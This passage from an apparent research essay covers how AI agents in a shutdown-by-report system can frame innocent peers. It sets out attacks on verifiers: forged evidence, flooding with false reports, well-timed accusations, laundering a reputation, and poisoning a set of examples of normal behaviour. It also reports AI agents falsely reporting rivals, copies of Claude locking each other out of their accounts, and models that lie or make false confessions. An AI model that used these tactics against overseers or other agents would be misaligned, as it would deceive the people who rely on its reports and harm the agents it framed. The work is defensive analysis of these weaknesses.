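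Replacing some of the voters with a different kind of program may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two kinds tended to make the same mistakes.

Even the 10 percent figure is too low for an agent that somebody is framing. AI judges often accept false accusations, and a forgery that fools one copy of a model will probably fool the others. A vote among the copies is then barely more reliable than a single judge.

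### Flooding the verifier

Flooding a verifier with false reports can defeat it even if it never makes a mistake. Suppose the owner now runs 200 agents, and the verifier can check 100 reports an hour. Each hour, honest agents file 20 genuine reports and an attacker adds 400 false ones. If the verifier picks reports at random, it checks 100 of the 420, or 24 percent. That includes about five of the 20 genuine reports, and the owner never finds out about the other 15.

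An attacker can cancel out added checking capacity by sending more false reports. If the owner doubles capacity to 200 checks an hour, the share of reports checked rises to 48 percent, but the attacker can push it back to 24 percent by sending another 420 false reports an hour. Filing a report usually takes much less work than checking one.

If the owner acts on reports without checking them, the attacker can stop the whole fleet of 200 agents with just one false report against each.

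If unexamined reports lapse instead, and the verifier picks at random, a faulty agent needs 1,980 false reports to cut a genuine report's chance of being checked to 5 percent. If the verifier takes reports in order of arrival, 100 false reports at the start of each hour will block every genuine one that comes later. If it takes the most alarming reports first, the faulty agent only has to write alarming reports. Keeping every report in a queue doesn't solve the problem either, because the queue would grow by 320 reports an hour, and after three hours a new report would wait almost ten hours.

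Rate limits are better because an attacker needs more identities to send more reports. If each agent may file two reports an hour, Agent 8 can add only two false ones and would need 200 identities to send 400, so the limit works only if identities are hard to get. It also restricts honest agents. If Agent 5, the auditor, would have filed 12 of the 20 genuine reports, the limit blocks ten of them, half of the total, even without a flood. Agent 8 could also provoke Agent 5 into using its two reports on something trivial and then misbehave for the rest of the hour. If the owner exempts Agent 5 from the limit, Agent 5 becomes the best agent for an attacker to deceive or take over.

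*CATS* (2025), a trust system for networks of vehicles, uses a rate limit of this kind. Two votes from different vehicles, cast in separate time windows, temporarily exclude a third vehicle. Each voter then loses its vote for much longer than the exclusion lasts. Two colluding vehicles can still exclude an innocent one, but it returns before they can vote again. Honest voters also lose their votes, so an attacker might sacrifice one obviously bad vehicle to use up the votes of nearby vehicles, then attack with another. Penalizing only false reports avoids this problem but requires a way to tell which reports were false.

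By 2001, attackers had tools for flooding detectors with false alarms. Snort, an open-source program, compared network traffic with a list of patterns from known attacks. Since the patterns were public, other programs could produce harmless traffic that matched them. *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (Patton, Yurcik and Doss, 2001) reports that one such tool, Stick, could imitate 450 attacks in two seconds, all of which appeared to come from random addresses. Another, Snot, translated Snort's patterns directly into fake attacks. In *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*, Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) ran Snot against a newer version of Snort than it was made for, and Snot still set off the right alarm for 44 percent of the patterns.

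*Fun with Packets*, by Stick's author, explains the tool's purpose. Response teams plan for slightly more than the average number of emergencies, so a flood of false alarms makes their planning useless and forces them to handle only the most critical cases. A flood could also disable the detector itself. *Re: Stick DOS* (Cortez, 2001), a post to a security mailing list, reported that a commercial detector called RealSecure had switched itself off during a test of Stick.

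Patton and colleagues were more worried about quieter attacks. They thought competent administrators would recognise a flood from Stick and soon find ways to stop it. A patient attacker could instead trigger the same false alarm repeatedly until the administrator ignored it, then use the real attack that the alarm was meant to catch. An attacker could also frame an innocent machine by forging the source of traffic so that the machine seemed to be attacking another.

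Human reviewers are vulnerable to all of this because they get used to false alarms. Nguyen and colleagues warn that people who have to approve too many agent actions start to click "Approve All". Toulouse and colleagues point out that attackers may raise false alarms as part of a long-term plan to make administrators stop trusting the detector. In the warehouse, a clerk who has seen hundreds of false reports about Agent 3 may dismiss the next one even if it is true, or may confirm it without reading it if the clerk has to stop agents by default.

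### Which changes reduce both kinds of error?

Axelsson explains why greater sensitivity leads to more false alarms by plotting a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate, which gives a ROC curve. A detector that flags nothing scores zero on both, and one that flags everything scores 100 percent on both. Making a given detector more or less sensitive only moves it along the curve between these points. Changing the number of guilty votes required does the same, as does telling an AI verifier to be more careful, if that only makes it more likely to condemn.

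Better evidence can improve both rates. In the vote, suppose each honest agent is right 95 percent of the time instead of 90, with mistakes still independent. With six votes required, the chance of stopping a guilty colluder rises from 85 to 96 percent, and the chance of stopping a framed agent falls from 1.6 to 0.2 percent. More independent voters also help. If the owner adds ten honest agents that are right 90 percent of the time and requires ten guilty votes, the figures are 99.99 and 0.05 percent. But if the honest agents all make the same mistakes, the figures are 90 and 10 percent with or without the ten extra agents.

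Checking the context of an alarm can provide better evidence. Patton and colleagues proposed that Snort check whether a suspicious packet belonged to a real connection between two machines, which a single forged packet would not. The warehouse verifier could also check whether the goods in a complaint about Agent 3 ever left the building. A forger would then have to fake two consistent records.

Better training can help too. The detectors that raised many false alarms about unfamiliar tools had no unknown tools in their training data. Abbasi and colleagues retrained the better of the two with some tool names randomly hidden. When they hid every name in the test, its false positive rate was at most 7 percent, compared with 74 percent before retraining. It was no worse at recognising attacks when the tools were known.

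Switching to a newer model helps less reliably. The same researchers ran AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for checking whether an agent is pursuing a goal its user did not set, on two language models. On recorded agent runs from a benchmark called AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless sessions and Llama 3.3 70B flagged 17 percent, while both caught about nine in ten hijacked sessions. On the synthetic sessions, Claude wrongly flagged 31 percent and Llama 22 percent. Claude, the newer model, also caught slightly more of the hijacked sessions there, so the difference in that test was mainly that it flagged more sessions of both kinds.

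A verifier can also gather more evidence before it decides. Huangfu and Bai (2023), in *A Cooperative Statistical Approach for Abnormal Node Detection with Adversary Resistance*, studied networks in which a group of devices sends data through one lead device. The members report how much data the leader loses, and some send false reports, either to frame a healthy leader or to protect a bad one. A trusted computer discards reports that differ too much from the rest, combines the likelihood ratios of the remaining reports and compares the result with a threshold. Huangfu and Bai proved that both error rates can shrink exponentially as observations accumulate, but only if the devices that send false reports send less than half of the data. In their simulations, the method was right 99 percent of the time when some devices sent false reports.

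Waiting for more evidence lets a faulty agent keep running. It helps only if the additional evidence reflects the accused agent itself rather than something an attacker is doing to it. If Agent 8 keeps withholding the stock figures, Agent 3 will keep sending extra requests, and every hour of accurate observation will make the verifier more certain that Agent 3 is faulty.

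## How far does the comparison with autoimmune disease hold?

The comparison works well for a verifier that makes honest mistakes but poorly for one that is being deceived. In an autoimmune disease, immune cells attack healthy tissue, much as an oversensitive verifier condemns healthy agents. Nobody gains from that attack, whereas Agent 8 gains a great deal when Agent 3 is shut down. A closer match for deception is a disease of oats in which a fungus feeds on the cells that the plant's own defences kill.

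### Three safeguards and their copies in software

Immune cells recognise their targets with receptors, surface molecules that fit some shapes and not others. The body makes an enormous variety of them, so that some will fit a microbe it has never encountered. According to the 2025 review *Multiple sclerosis*, this variety also makes it more likely that some receptors fit the body's own tissue. *Autoimmune lymphoproliferative immunodeficiencies (ALPID) in childhood* (2023) reports that up to 75 percent of the antibodies that immature B cells make react to the body itself.

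The body guards against autoimmune disease partly by removing immune cells that react to its own molecules. T cells, which direct or carry out many immune attacks, mature in a small organ called the thymus, and *Immune Tolerance Regulation Is Critical to Immune Homeostasis* (2025) describes how most of the self-reactive ones die there. A shutdown system could similarly test every detection rule on behaviour known to be innocent and discard any rule that raises an alarm.

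In *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994) tested this idea on computer files. Their program cut a file into short strings, which they called "self", and generated random strings as candidate detectors. It threw away every candidate that resembled a piece of the file. The remaining detectors could match only something not in the original, so a later match meant that the file had changed.

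In one test, 46 detectors protected 128 strings. Each detector had about a 5 percent chance of matching a random new string, so the chance that all 46 would miss one was roughly 0.95^46, or 9 percent. In practice they missed about 16 percent. Avoiding false alarms this way took a lot of computation, because the program had to generate almost 35,000 candidate detectors to find 46 that it could keep.

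Forrest and colleagues noted that their method suits data that stays fairly stable, and that the data must be clean when the program makes the detectors. Working agents don't meet the first condition well. Agent 3's ordinary behaviour, for example, changes whenever it gets a new tool or a new kind of order. An insider can exploit the second condition. If Agent 8 is already misbehaving while the owner collects examples of normal conduct, the owner will discard the rules that would have caught it.

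*Autoimmune Diseases* (2025) explains that some self-reactive cells escape removal in the thymus and reach the rest of the body, where other safeguards have to hold them back. One safeguard is that a T cell that meets its target normally also needs a separate signal from the cell displaying that target. Without it, the T cell becomes unresponsive, as *Targeting the pMHC–TCR Interaction* (2026) describes. This suggests that a shutdown system should not let a single detector stop an agent without confirmation from another source.

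In *Immunity by Design* (1999), Hofmeyr and Forrest tested a system with both safeguards on traffic from 50 computers at the University of New Mexico. The system learned which connections were normal from 43 days of traffic, then monitored seven more days. New but harmless connections caused 74 false alarms a day. When a detector had to match ten times before raising an alarm, the number fell to 8. They then added a person as the second signal. If nobody confirmed an alarm by email within a day, the system deleted the detector that had raised it. This halved the false alarms to 4 a day, and the system still detected all eight intrusions in separate test data.

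The last improvement depends on Hofmeyr and Forrest's assumption that the person would never confirm a false alarm, but someone framing a machine would try to get a false alarm confirmed. They had in mind an attacker who wants to go unnoticed, and rejected a design in which the person would report false alarms instead of real ones, because an intruder could then send messages dismissing its own attack as harmless. An attacker who wants Agent 3 stopped would instead forge the confirmation, so a second signal protects Agent 3 only if Agent 8 cannot produce it too.

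Another part of their design would make framing easier. To catch attacks that come from many places at once, the system imitated inflammation by becoming more sensitive on a machine each time a different detector there found its first match. An attacker could presumably set off a few detectors with odd but harmless traffic, and the machine's next unfamiliar connection would then be more likely to raise an alarm.

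### Cells that hold back other cells

Regulatory T cells keep other immune cells from attacking the body, and Mary Brunkow, Fred Ramsdell and Shimon Sakaguchi won the 2025 Nobel Prize in medicine for their work on them. Karolinska Institutet's *The 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine* (2025) explains that people with a mutation in Foxp3, the gene that governs the development of these cells, get a serious autoimmune disease called IPEX. The thymus and the second signal are evidently not enough to prevent autoimmune disease without regulatory T cells. A shutdown system could likewise have a component whose only function is to restrain the agents that make accusations.

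Robot engineers have tested a version of this. *To err is robotic, to tolerate immunological* (Tarapore, Lima and colleagues, 2015) starts from a mathematical model with two kinds of T cell. Attacking cells multiply when they meet their target with no regulatory cell beside them, while regulatory cells multiply only beside an attacking cell. In the model, attacking cells prevail when their target is rare, but when it is common and persistent, regulatory cells can take over and the body tolerates it.

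Each robot in a simulated swarm of up to 100 ran its own copy of the model, with its neighbours' behaviour as the targets. The model tolerated whatever most of them were doing, even if they had only just started, and flagged a robot that did something few others did. The researchers gave one robot a fault, such as driving straight ahead as if a sensor had broken. The method picked out the faulty robot while the rest of the swarm switched between tasks such as flocking and dispersing. A detector with a fixed definition of normal behaviour would have trouble with those switches.

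*Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) used a more realistic simulation. Twenty robots with noisy, short-range sensors recorded six yes-or-no features of each neighbour, such as whether it was moving. They pooled their observations and voted on whether the neighbour was faulty. The designer could accept slower detection in return for fewer false positives. The researchers report a low false positive rate, but no robot in the simulation deliberately sent false reports.

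This method would be hard to use in the warehouse even if nobody lied. Robots in a swarm do much the same thing, so one that behaves differently probably has a fault. Agent 5 always behaves differently because it is the only auditor among the ten agents. Colluders could also exploit this method by changing what is common. If most of the agents adopted a shortcut that the owner had forbidden, an agent that kept to the owner's rules would count as abnormal.

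When all the robots in a swarm wear out together, there may be no healthy majority to compare them with, even without an attack. O'Keeffe (2024), in *Detecting and Diagnosing Faults in Autonomous Robot Swarms*, simulated this with up to 20 robots whose motors and sensors all degraded gradually. O'Keeffe's system, modelled on antibodies, kept the swarm at 70 to 97 percent of its ideal performance on average. It aimed to detect worn robots while they could still drive back for repairs. O'Keeffe cites earlier work in which such early maintenance often worked better than shutting faulty robots down or isolating them.

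### When an enemy feeds on the defence

An infection can set off an autoimmune disease. Karolinska Institutet notes that many microbes have come to resemble human cells, which camouflages them. An immune response against such a microbe may then also damage the tissue it resembles. The standard example is rheumatic fever, in which the response to a streptococcal throat infection can injure the heart. But the bacterium does not benefit from a damaged heart valve. Similarly, an intruder in the warehouse could cause a mistake without intending to if a rule written to catch it also caught Agent 3, because Agent 3's traffic happened to look similar.

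The oat fungus does benefit. In the 1940s, Victoria blight severely reduced American harvests of oats descended from a variety named Victoria. The fungus responsible, *Cochliobolus victoriae*, produces a toxin called victorin. In *Tricking the guard*, Lorang, Kidarsa and colleagues (2012) used *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard that biologists often study, to work out how victorin makes a plant susceptible.

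According to Oregon State University, where the team worked, victorin binds to a protein in the plant cell called TRX-h5. Another protein, LOV1, guards TRX-h5 and makes the cell kill itself when something interferes with TRX-h5. This defence works well against a fungus that needs living cells, because the fungus starves. But *Cochliobolus victoriae* eats dead cells, so the defence feeds it. The researchers suspect that the same thing happens in oats.

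*Effectors of plants pathogenic fungi and fungal like microbes* (2025) describes this as a wider pattern among fungi that live on dead tissue, so victorin is not an isolated case.

Victorin really does interfere with TRX-h5 rather than forging signs of interference, so a more careful guard would detect the same thing. In the terms used for AI agents, this is an induced anomaly. The alarm is also correct in that a fungus is attacking, but killing the cell is the wrong response because this particular fungus benefits from the cell's death. This is one more reason for a verifier to consider who would benefit from a shutdown.

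Breeders ended the blight by developing oats without the gene that made the Victoria varieties susceptible, but biologists believe that the same gene protected the plants from another fungus, crown rust. According to *Death Be Not Proud* (2013), the blight fungus can make *Arabidopsis* sick only if the plant has the gene LOV1, so one gene can both protect a plant and expose it to disease. An owner could similarly end framing by abolishing peer termination, but would then need another way to deal with agents that really are faulty.

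The parallel is still loose. Each plant cell triggers and carries out its own death, with no accuser to question or verifier to persuade. We can therefore learn little from victorin about false testimony, which is the easier attack for an agent that can write reports.

### When frequent false alarms are worth having

People who favour sensitive detectors can cite another idea from biology. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, argues that protective responses such as pain, vomiting and panic should often occur when nothing is wrong, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed danger can be fatal. For the same reason, people put up with a smoke detector that goes off when they burn toast.

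In Nesse's example, a person hears a noise that could be a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and failing to flee from a real lion does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a lion is above 100/10,000, or 1 percent. At that threshold, 99 of every 100 escapes are unnecessary, but fleeing is still the right policy. The rule is close to the threshold formula for shutdowns, except that Nesse counts the calories used in fleeing even when the lion is real.

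The argument holds only if nobody is making the noises to get the person to run. Suppose 50 noises occur in a season and one is a lion. Fleeing every time burns 5,000 calories, half the loss from one lion attack. Now suppose a rival who wants the person's berry patch learns to make the same noise and adds 450 more. Fleeing every time would burn 50,000 calories and leave the berries to the rival 500 times. But the chance that a given noise is a lion has dropped to 0.2 percent, so a person following Nesse's rule would stay put and be attacked when the lion came.

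The calculation also assumes that every false alarm does the same amount of harm. Wind rustles the grass at random times, but a rival can wait until the berries are ripe to raise a false alarm. Similarly, Agent 8 would accuse Agent 3 just before the busiest shift, when shutting Agent 3 down would do the most harm.

Real smoke detectors have this problem too. *Identifying Characteristic Fire Properties with Stationary and Non-Stationary Fire Alarm Systems* (2024) cites a technical standard that lists sabotage and the actions of competitors among the causes of false alarms. Even accidental false alarms do harm beyond the interruption. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* (2022) describes a project that fitted alarms in poor neighbourhoods of Cape Town, where cooking smoke and steam set them off so often that people stopped reacting and many households took them down. Nesse's formula does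 not account for people getting rid of their alarms.

Nesse limits the principle to cases where the response does little harm and the danger could do a lot. Permanently shutting down an agent rarely meets the first condition. The principle better supports a quarantine that triggers easily, if the restriction is short and easy to lift, but a rival can still gain by triggering it repeatedly.

### Allergy attacks and the Autoimmunity Rate

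Security researchers have studied deliberate attacks of this kind before. In the early 2000s, they were building programs to stop worms, malicious software that spreads between computers by itself. The programs examined suspicious traffic and automatically wrote signatures, which are patterns for a filter to block. Chung and Mok (2006), in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*, showed that an attacker could trick such a program into writing signatures for normal traffic, so that the network's own filter would block legitimate users.

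When a false accusation leads AI agents to shut down an innocent agent, "allergy" is a better name for the reaction than "autoimmunity", because an allergy needs an outside trigger. The comparison is still imperfect, because an attacker who frames an agent intends to cause the reaction, unlike pollen.

One fix was to compare each new signature with a collection of normal traffic and reject any that matched, as the thymus removes self-reactive cells. Chung and Mok (2007), in *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, found that this fails if normal traffic has certain common characteristics. They devised two attacks that got past the check and tested them on the signature generators Polygraph and Hamsa. The resulting filters would have blocked between 10 and 100 percent of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google.

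That result matters for recent attempts to give AI agents an immune system. *Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design with six layers, including tamper-resistant hardware that proves an agent's identity and a network through which agents share defences. The paper calls each defence a "vaccine", which may be a written rule or a small change to the model's internal computation.

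Before an agent receives a vaccine, a component called the Thymus Simulator tests it on a collection of harmless agent behaviours. The simulator calculates the Autoimmunity Rate, which is the fraction of these behaviours that the vaccine blocks. It rejects the vaccine if the rate exceeds a tolerance, typically between 1 and 5 percent, or if the vaccine makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal.

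The Autoimmunity Rate is a false positive rate that counts behaviours instead of agents, so even a low rate can affect most innocent agents. Suppose a vaccine has a rate of 1 percent and its mistakes are independent. An innocent agent that does 100 things in a day then has a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99^100) of being blocked at least once. At a rate of 5 percent, a block is almost certain. These blocks may be tolerable if the agent can try another way, but they would be disastrous if the owner treated each one as evidence for a shutdown.

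The simulator also relies on the kind of check that Chung and Mok defeated. Its collection of harmless behaviours grows as the agents work, which should help it handle legitimate changes in their jobs. But, as with Forrest's file checker, an insider's early misconduct could end up among the harmless examples. A vaccine that passes the check goes out to the other agents with a signature that proves where it came from but not that it is correct, so one successful deception could make every agent in the warehouse block Agent 3's normal messages.

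A wrongful accusation could also affect other agents through the group's health score. Shen and colleagues calculate this score as 1 minus the ratio of the standard deviation of the agents' health scores to their average. If ten agents all score 0.9, the group scores 1. If a framed agent's score falls to 0.1, the group's falls to about 0.71, although nothing is wrong with any of the agents. When the group score drops below a critical level, the system produces more vaccines. The equations for how an infection spreads have no term for harm from mistaken vaccines, so in the model more vaccination never hurts a healthy agent.

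Shen and colleagues do warn elsewhere that a tolerance set too high could paralyse the agents, that compromised peers might distribute malicious vaccines, and that nobody knows who would be responsible when the system blocks a harmless action. They also describe their work as a blueprint and have not run large-scale experiments, so the Autoimmunity Rate has been defined but not yet measured. It is still useful to ask for, and a company that advertises how many attacks its product catches should have to publish the rate alongside that figure.

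### What agents have that cells do not

Nearly all of a person's cells carry the same genes, so when a skin cell dies to stop an infection, its relatives preserve its genes. It would also gain nothing by getting a healthy neighbour killed. Cancer cells are the main exception. The immune safeguards work largely because the cells that send the signals don't benefit from false ones. AI agents, however, can have different owners who compete for the same customers, as in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, where marketing agents reported innocent rivals.

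Copies of one AI model are less like cells than their shared parameters might suggest. An agent's goals also depend on its instructions, so copies can be rivals. In Anthropic's experiment, three copies of Claude with incompatible orders locked each other out of their accounts.

A body can also survive losing cells, since it replaces most kinds. This has limits. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys so many of the cells that make insulin that the patient needs injections for life. The warehouse is close to such a limit from the start because it has only one auditor, Agent 5. A system that is right about 99 agents in 100 still fails if it is wrong about Agent 5.

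Hofmeyr and Forrest explain that a molecule called MHC carries protein fragments from inside a cell to its surface, where passing immune cells can inspect them. The nearest equivalent for an agent is a defence like AcMAS, which reads the model's internal activations. Unlike a cell, an agent can also explain itself, but it may lie, or confess to something it did not do, as many models did in Mao and colleagues' tests.

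Finally, an owner who has saved an agent's state can restart it after a wrongful shutdown, whereas a plant cell killed through LOV1 cannot be revived. Framing can still benefit an attacker, because Agent 8 may have shipped its orders by the time Agent 3 returns.

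## Can penalties and reputations stop false reports?

Penalties and reputations can make false reports much less effective, but only if the verifier is usually right and identities are hard to replace. Without penalties or reputations, Agent 8 can keep accusing Agent 3 until the verifier makes a mistake. An owner can counter this by charging Agent 8 for each accusation, or by giving its reports less weight each time one proves false.

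### Expelling the accuser too

In *Suicide for the Common Good* (2006), Clulow and Moore proposed an extreme penalty for making an accusation, which is permanent removal from the network. Their scheme was meant for networks of small wireless devices, such as sensors scattered over a battlefield, with no central authority to settle disputes. A device that catches another one misbehaving broadcasts a signed note that names both of them. The other devices check the signature and then permanently cut off both the accuser and the accused.

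The other devices act on the accusation without checking whether it is true. They do so because the accuser gives up its own place, which an honest device would not do without good reason and a dishonest one can do only once. An attacker with three devices can therefore remove at most three innocent ones. If three votes were enough to expel a device, the same attacker could expel every honest device, one after another.

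Let G be the attacker's gain from removing the victim, and V the value of the place it gives up. Framing benefits the attacker only if G is greater than V. If Agent 8 frames Agent 3 to take over its orders, G is zero, because Agent 8 will no longer be there to fill them.

But suppose a rival firm runs both Agent 8 and Agent 9. It can sacrifice Agent 9, which does little, to remove Agent 3, and Agent 8 then gets all of Agent 3's orders. It can also sacrifice Agent 9 to remove Agent 5, the auditor. Moore warned in 2007 that even an unsophisticated attacker could do great damage by sacrificing cheap devices to remove valuable ones. Clulow and Moore therefore required devices to have similar value, so that a tiny sensor could not remove a base station. They also suggested requiring two devices to sacrifice themselves for each one they remove. An owner could similarly require more agents to sacrifice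 themselves when accusing Agent 5.

A penalty also deters little if the attacker can easily replace what it loses. If the rival firm can register another agent for a dollar, framing Agent 3 costs a dollar, however valuable a place in the warehouse is. Both papers assume that some other mechanism prevents Sybil identities. This is a bigger assumption for AI agents than for battlefield sensors, because anyone with access to a model can start another copy in seconds. The penalty would have to take away something that a new copy doesn't automatically have, such as a cash deposit or a long record of good work.

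An attacker can also try to eliminate more than one honest device for each device it loses. In what Moore calls a flypaper attack, the attacker has a bad device misbehave in front of many honest ones to try to make several of them sacrifice themselves to remove it. Moore proposes that each accuser wait a random time before sending its note, and that every device accept only the earliest note. If the network has split into parts that can't communicate, the attack can still eliminate one honest device in each part. Moore suggests restoring all but one of these honest devices when the parts reconnect.

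Even when the rule works perfectly, it removes one honest device for every bad one. This may be acceptable for a thousand identical sensors. In the warehouse, if Agent 5 caught Agent 8, both would be removed, leaving no auditor to check Agents 9 and 10.

### When everyone waits for someone else

Honest agents also have to be willing to accept the penalty for making an accusation. Clulow and Moore assumed that honest agents would put the network's interest ahead of their own, which is reasonable if all the agents have the same owner. In *Revocation Games in Ephemeral Networks*, Raya, Manshaei and colleagues (2008) studied cars with different owners. The cars exchange radio warnings, and a malicious car might falsely report ice so that other drivers leave the road clear for it.

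A car that detects the lie can do nothing, vote to exclude the liar, or sacrifice its own identity to exclude the liar immediately. Raya and colleagues measured the loss from each option in pseudonyms, the temporary identities that cars use for privacy. Each car has a limited supply. Self-sacrifice uses up one pseudonym, and a vote uses up some fraction of one.

Suppose three cars take turns deciding whether to exclude a liar, and each will lose two pseudonyms if none of them does. If the first two do nothing, the third will give up one pseudonym to exclude the liar rather than lose two. The first two can predict this, so they wait. In simulations, cars often drove out of range before the last one could act, and no car ever excluded a liar.

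Raya and colleagues got better results by assuming that the harm grows the longer the liar stays, which gives cars a reason to act early. In their protocol, RevoGame, each car estimates what it would currently lose by each action and chooses the one with the smallest loss. In a simulation of 303 cars in Manhattan, RevoGame excluded attackers about as well as self-sacrifice alone but excluded far fewer honest cars. A fixed requirement of five votes protected honest cars well when attackers were rare but badly when they were common.

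They also calculated how many votes to require. Requiring more votes lengthens the wait but reduces the number of honest cars that colluding attackers can exclude. They put the combined harm at n + M/n, where n is the number of votes required and M is the number of attackers. This is lowest when n is the square root of M. With nine attackers, the total is 10 if one vote is required (1 + 9), 6 if three are required (3 + 3), and 10 if nine are required (9 + 1).

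In the Manhattan simulation, RevoGame usually settled on a single vote to exclude a car, which used up only 0.02 pseudonyms. Such a small loss was tolerable because the exclusion was local and temporary, and a central authority made any permanent decision. It would be much too small for peer termination. The simulated attackers colluded to exclude honest cars, but they did not choose strategically between voting and self-sacrifice, a case Raya and colleagues left to future work.

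In *Optimal Revocations in Ephemeral Networks*, Bilogrevic, Manshaei and colleagues added incentives for cars to take part in revocation, and report that these guarantee the removal of malicious cars even if they collude. Rewards address the problem of every car waiting for another to act. But if a reward depends only on whether an accusation succeeds, an attacker who succeeds with a false accusation also receives it.

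### Five rules for handling a report

Penalising every accuser discourages honest reports as much as false ones. An owner with a verifier can limit penalties to the reports it rejects. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt compared five rules, four of which use a verifier, in their marketing, chatbot and fishing simulations.

Their simplest rule, Naive, removes any agent that another agent reports.

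Checked sends every report to a verifier first. The verifier was Qwen3-0.6B, a language model small enough to run on every report. It read the norms, the reporter's stated reason and the accused agent's actions over the last three rounds, but not the accused agent's private reasoning. It gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and only a score of 1 led to removal.

Checked lets an agent whose false report is rejected try again without penalty. Suppose the verifier wrongly accepts 5 percent of false reports, independently each time. If Agent 8 files a false report about Agent 3 in each of 15 rounds, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95^15, or 54 percent.

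Backfire, like Clulow and Moore's scheme, puts the reporter's own place at risk, but it removes the reporter only if the verifier rejects the report. Let q be the chance that the verifier believes a false report, G the reporter's gain if it is believed, and V the reporter's loss if it is removed. The reporter gains on average from framing another agent when q × G is greater than (1 − q) × V. G must be more than nine times V if the verifier believes one false report in ten, but only more than V if it believes half of them.

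RepVote gives each agent a reporter reputation, a score for how often its past reports proved valid. The formula is

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + f),

where ρ is the reputation, v is the number of the agent's reports that the verifier has confirmed, and f is the number it has rejected. The constants α and β set the starting reputation, as if each new agent already had α confirmed reports and β rejected ones. Ye and Steinhardt used α = 2 and β = 1, so everyone starts at 2/3.

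When an agent reports Agent 3, the system adds the reporter's reputation to Agent 3's suspicion score. If the score reaches 2/3, the verifier examines Agent 3 and decides whether to remove it. The system then updates the reputation of every agent that contributed to the score and resets the score to zero. A new agent can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a reputation of 0.50 needs to report again or have another agent support its report.

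EscRepVote uses the same procedure with a harsher formula:

ρ = (α + v) / (α + β + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

The penalty factor k sets how much more a rejected report counts than a confirmed one. With k = 3, the first rejected report adds 3 to the bottom of the fraction, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9.

Suppose Agent 8 has filed one valid report and two false ones, and the verifier judged all three correctly. Its reputation is (2 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 2) = 3/6, or 0.50, under RepVote and (2 + 1) / (2 + 1 + 1 + 3 × (1 + 2)) = 3/13, or 0.23, under EscRepVote. Two reports from agents with this record are enough to trigger a check under RepVote, while EscRepVote requires three.

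Under both rules, an agent's reputation determines only whether the verifier checks its report. Agent 8 still has to fool the verifier to get Agent 3 removed, and a bad reputation gives it fewer chances to try. The rules probably worked mainly by keeping liars' reports from being checked. They may not have deterred anyone in the experiment, because agents were not told when their reports failed and so could not see their own reputations fall.

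### Laundering a reputation

An agent can protect its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones, which Ye and Steinhardt call laundering. Under RepVote, an agent whose reports are false half the time ends up with a reputation of about 0.50, however many lies it tells. If only a quarter of its reports are false, it ends up at 0.75 and can trigger a check alone at any time. For example, Agent 8 could report a trivial but real offence three times and then falsely accuse Agent 3.

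Counting each false report three times makes this harder but doesn't prevent it. The score of the agent that lies half the time then settles at 0.25 instead of 0.50, so the system still can't distinguish an agent that has told ten lies from one that has told a thousand.

If an agent keeps escalating, its reputation falls towards zero instead of settling. When it doubles both its true and its false reports, the credit for the true ones doubles, but the penalty for the false ones roughly quadruples. The table shows how many confirmed reports an agent needs to get back to its starting reputation of 2/3.

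| False reports | RepVote | Fixed triple penalty | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 12 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 | 30 | 90 |
| 10 | 20 | 60 | 330 |

An attacker that files 300 reports and keeps its reputation from dropping below 2/3 can include 100 false ones under RepVote, 42 under the fixed penalty and only 9 under EscRepVote. Nine may still be enough, because the attacker can build up credit with true reports and then file all nine false ones in a single afternoon.

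The same mathematics also lowers the reputations of honest agents that report often. Ye and Steinhardt proved that under EscRepVote, an agent's reputation eventually falls to zero if a constant share of its reports is rejected, even if that share is tiny. Suppose the verifier confirms 95 percent of the reports from Agent 5, the auditor. After 100 reports, Agent 5's reputation is 0.68, just above the threshold. It falls to 0.54 after 200 reports and 0.20 after 1,000. Agent 2, which files two reports a year, keeps its good reputation much longer.

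The simulations lasted only 15 rounds, too few to reveal this problem. An owner could stop counting old mistakes, but a liar could then wait until its lies no longer counted. Scaling the penalty to the share of false reports would protect Agent 5, but it would bring back the stable reputation that makes laundering possible.

### How well the rules worked

Ye and Steinhardt scored each rule by normalised AUC (area under the curve), the same measure they had used for unchecked reports. After every round, they plotted the share of norm violators removed so far against the share of innocent agents removed, which is the false positive rate. They then divided the area under this curve by the area that random removal would produce over the same range of false positive rates, so random removal scores 1.

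Suppose a rule removes agents at a steady pace until 60 percent of violators and 20 percent of innocent agents are gone. The area under its path is 1/2 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.06. Random removal would give 1/2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02, so the rule scores 3. A rule that stops after removing 6 percent of violators and 2 percent of innocent agents also scores 3, although it leaves nearly all violators in place. The score therefore measures how selective a rule is but not how many violators it removes.

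These are the scores in all 12 settings, which combine the three simulations with the four ways of making bad agents:

| Setting | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, win at any cost | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint about reports | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
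| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
| Chatbots, win at any cost | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint about reports | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to misuse reports | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, fine-tuned | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
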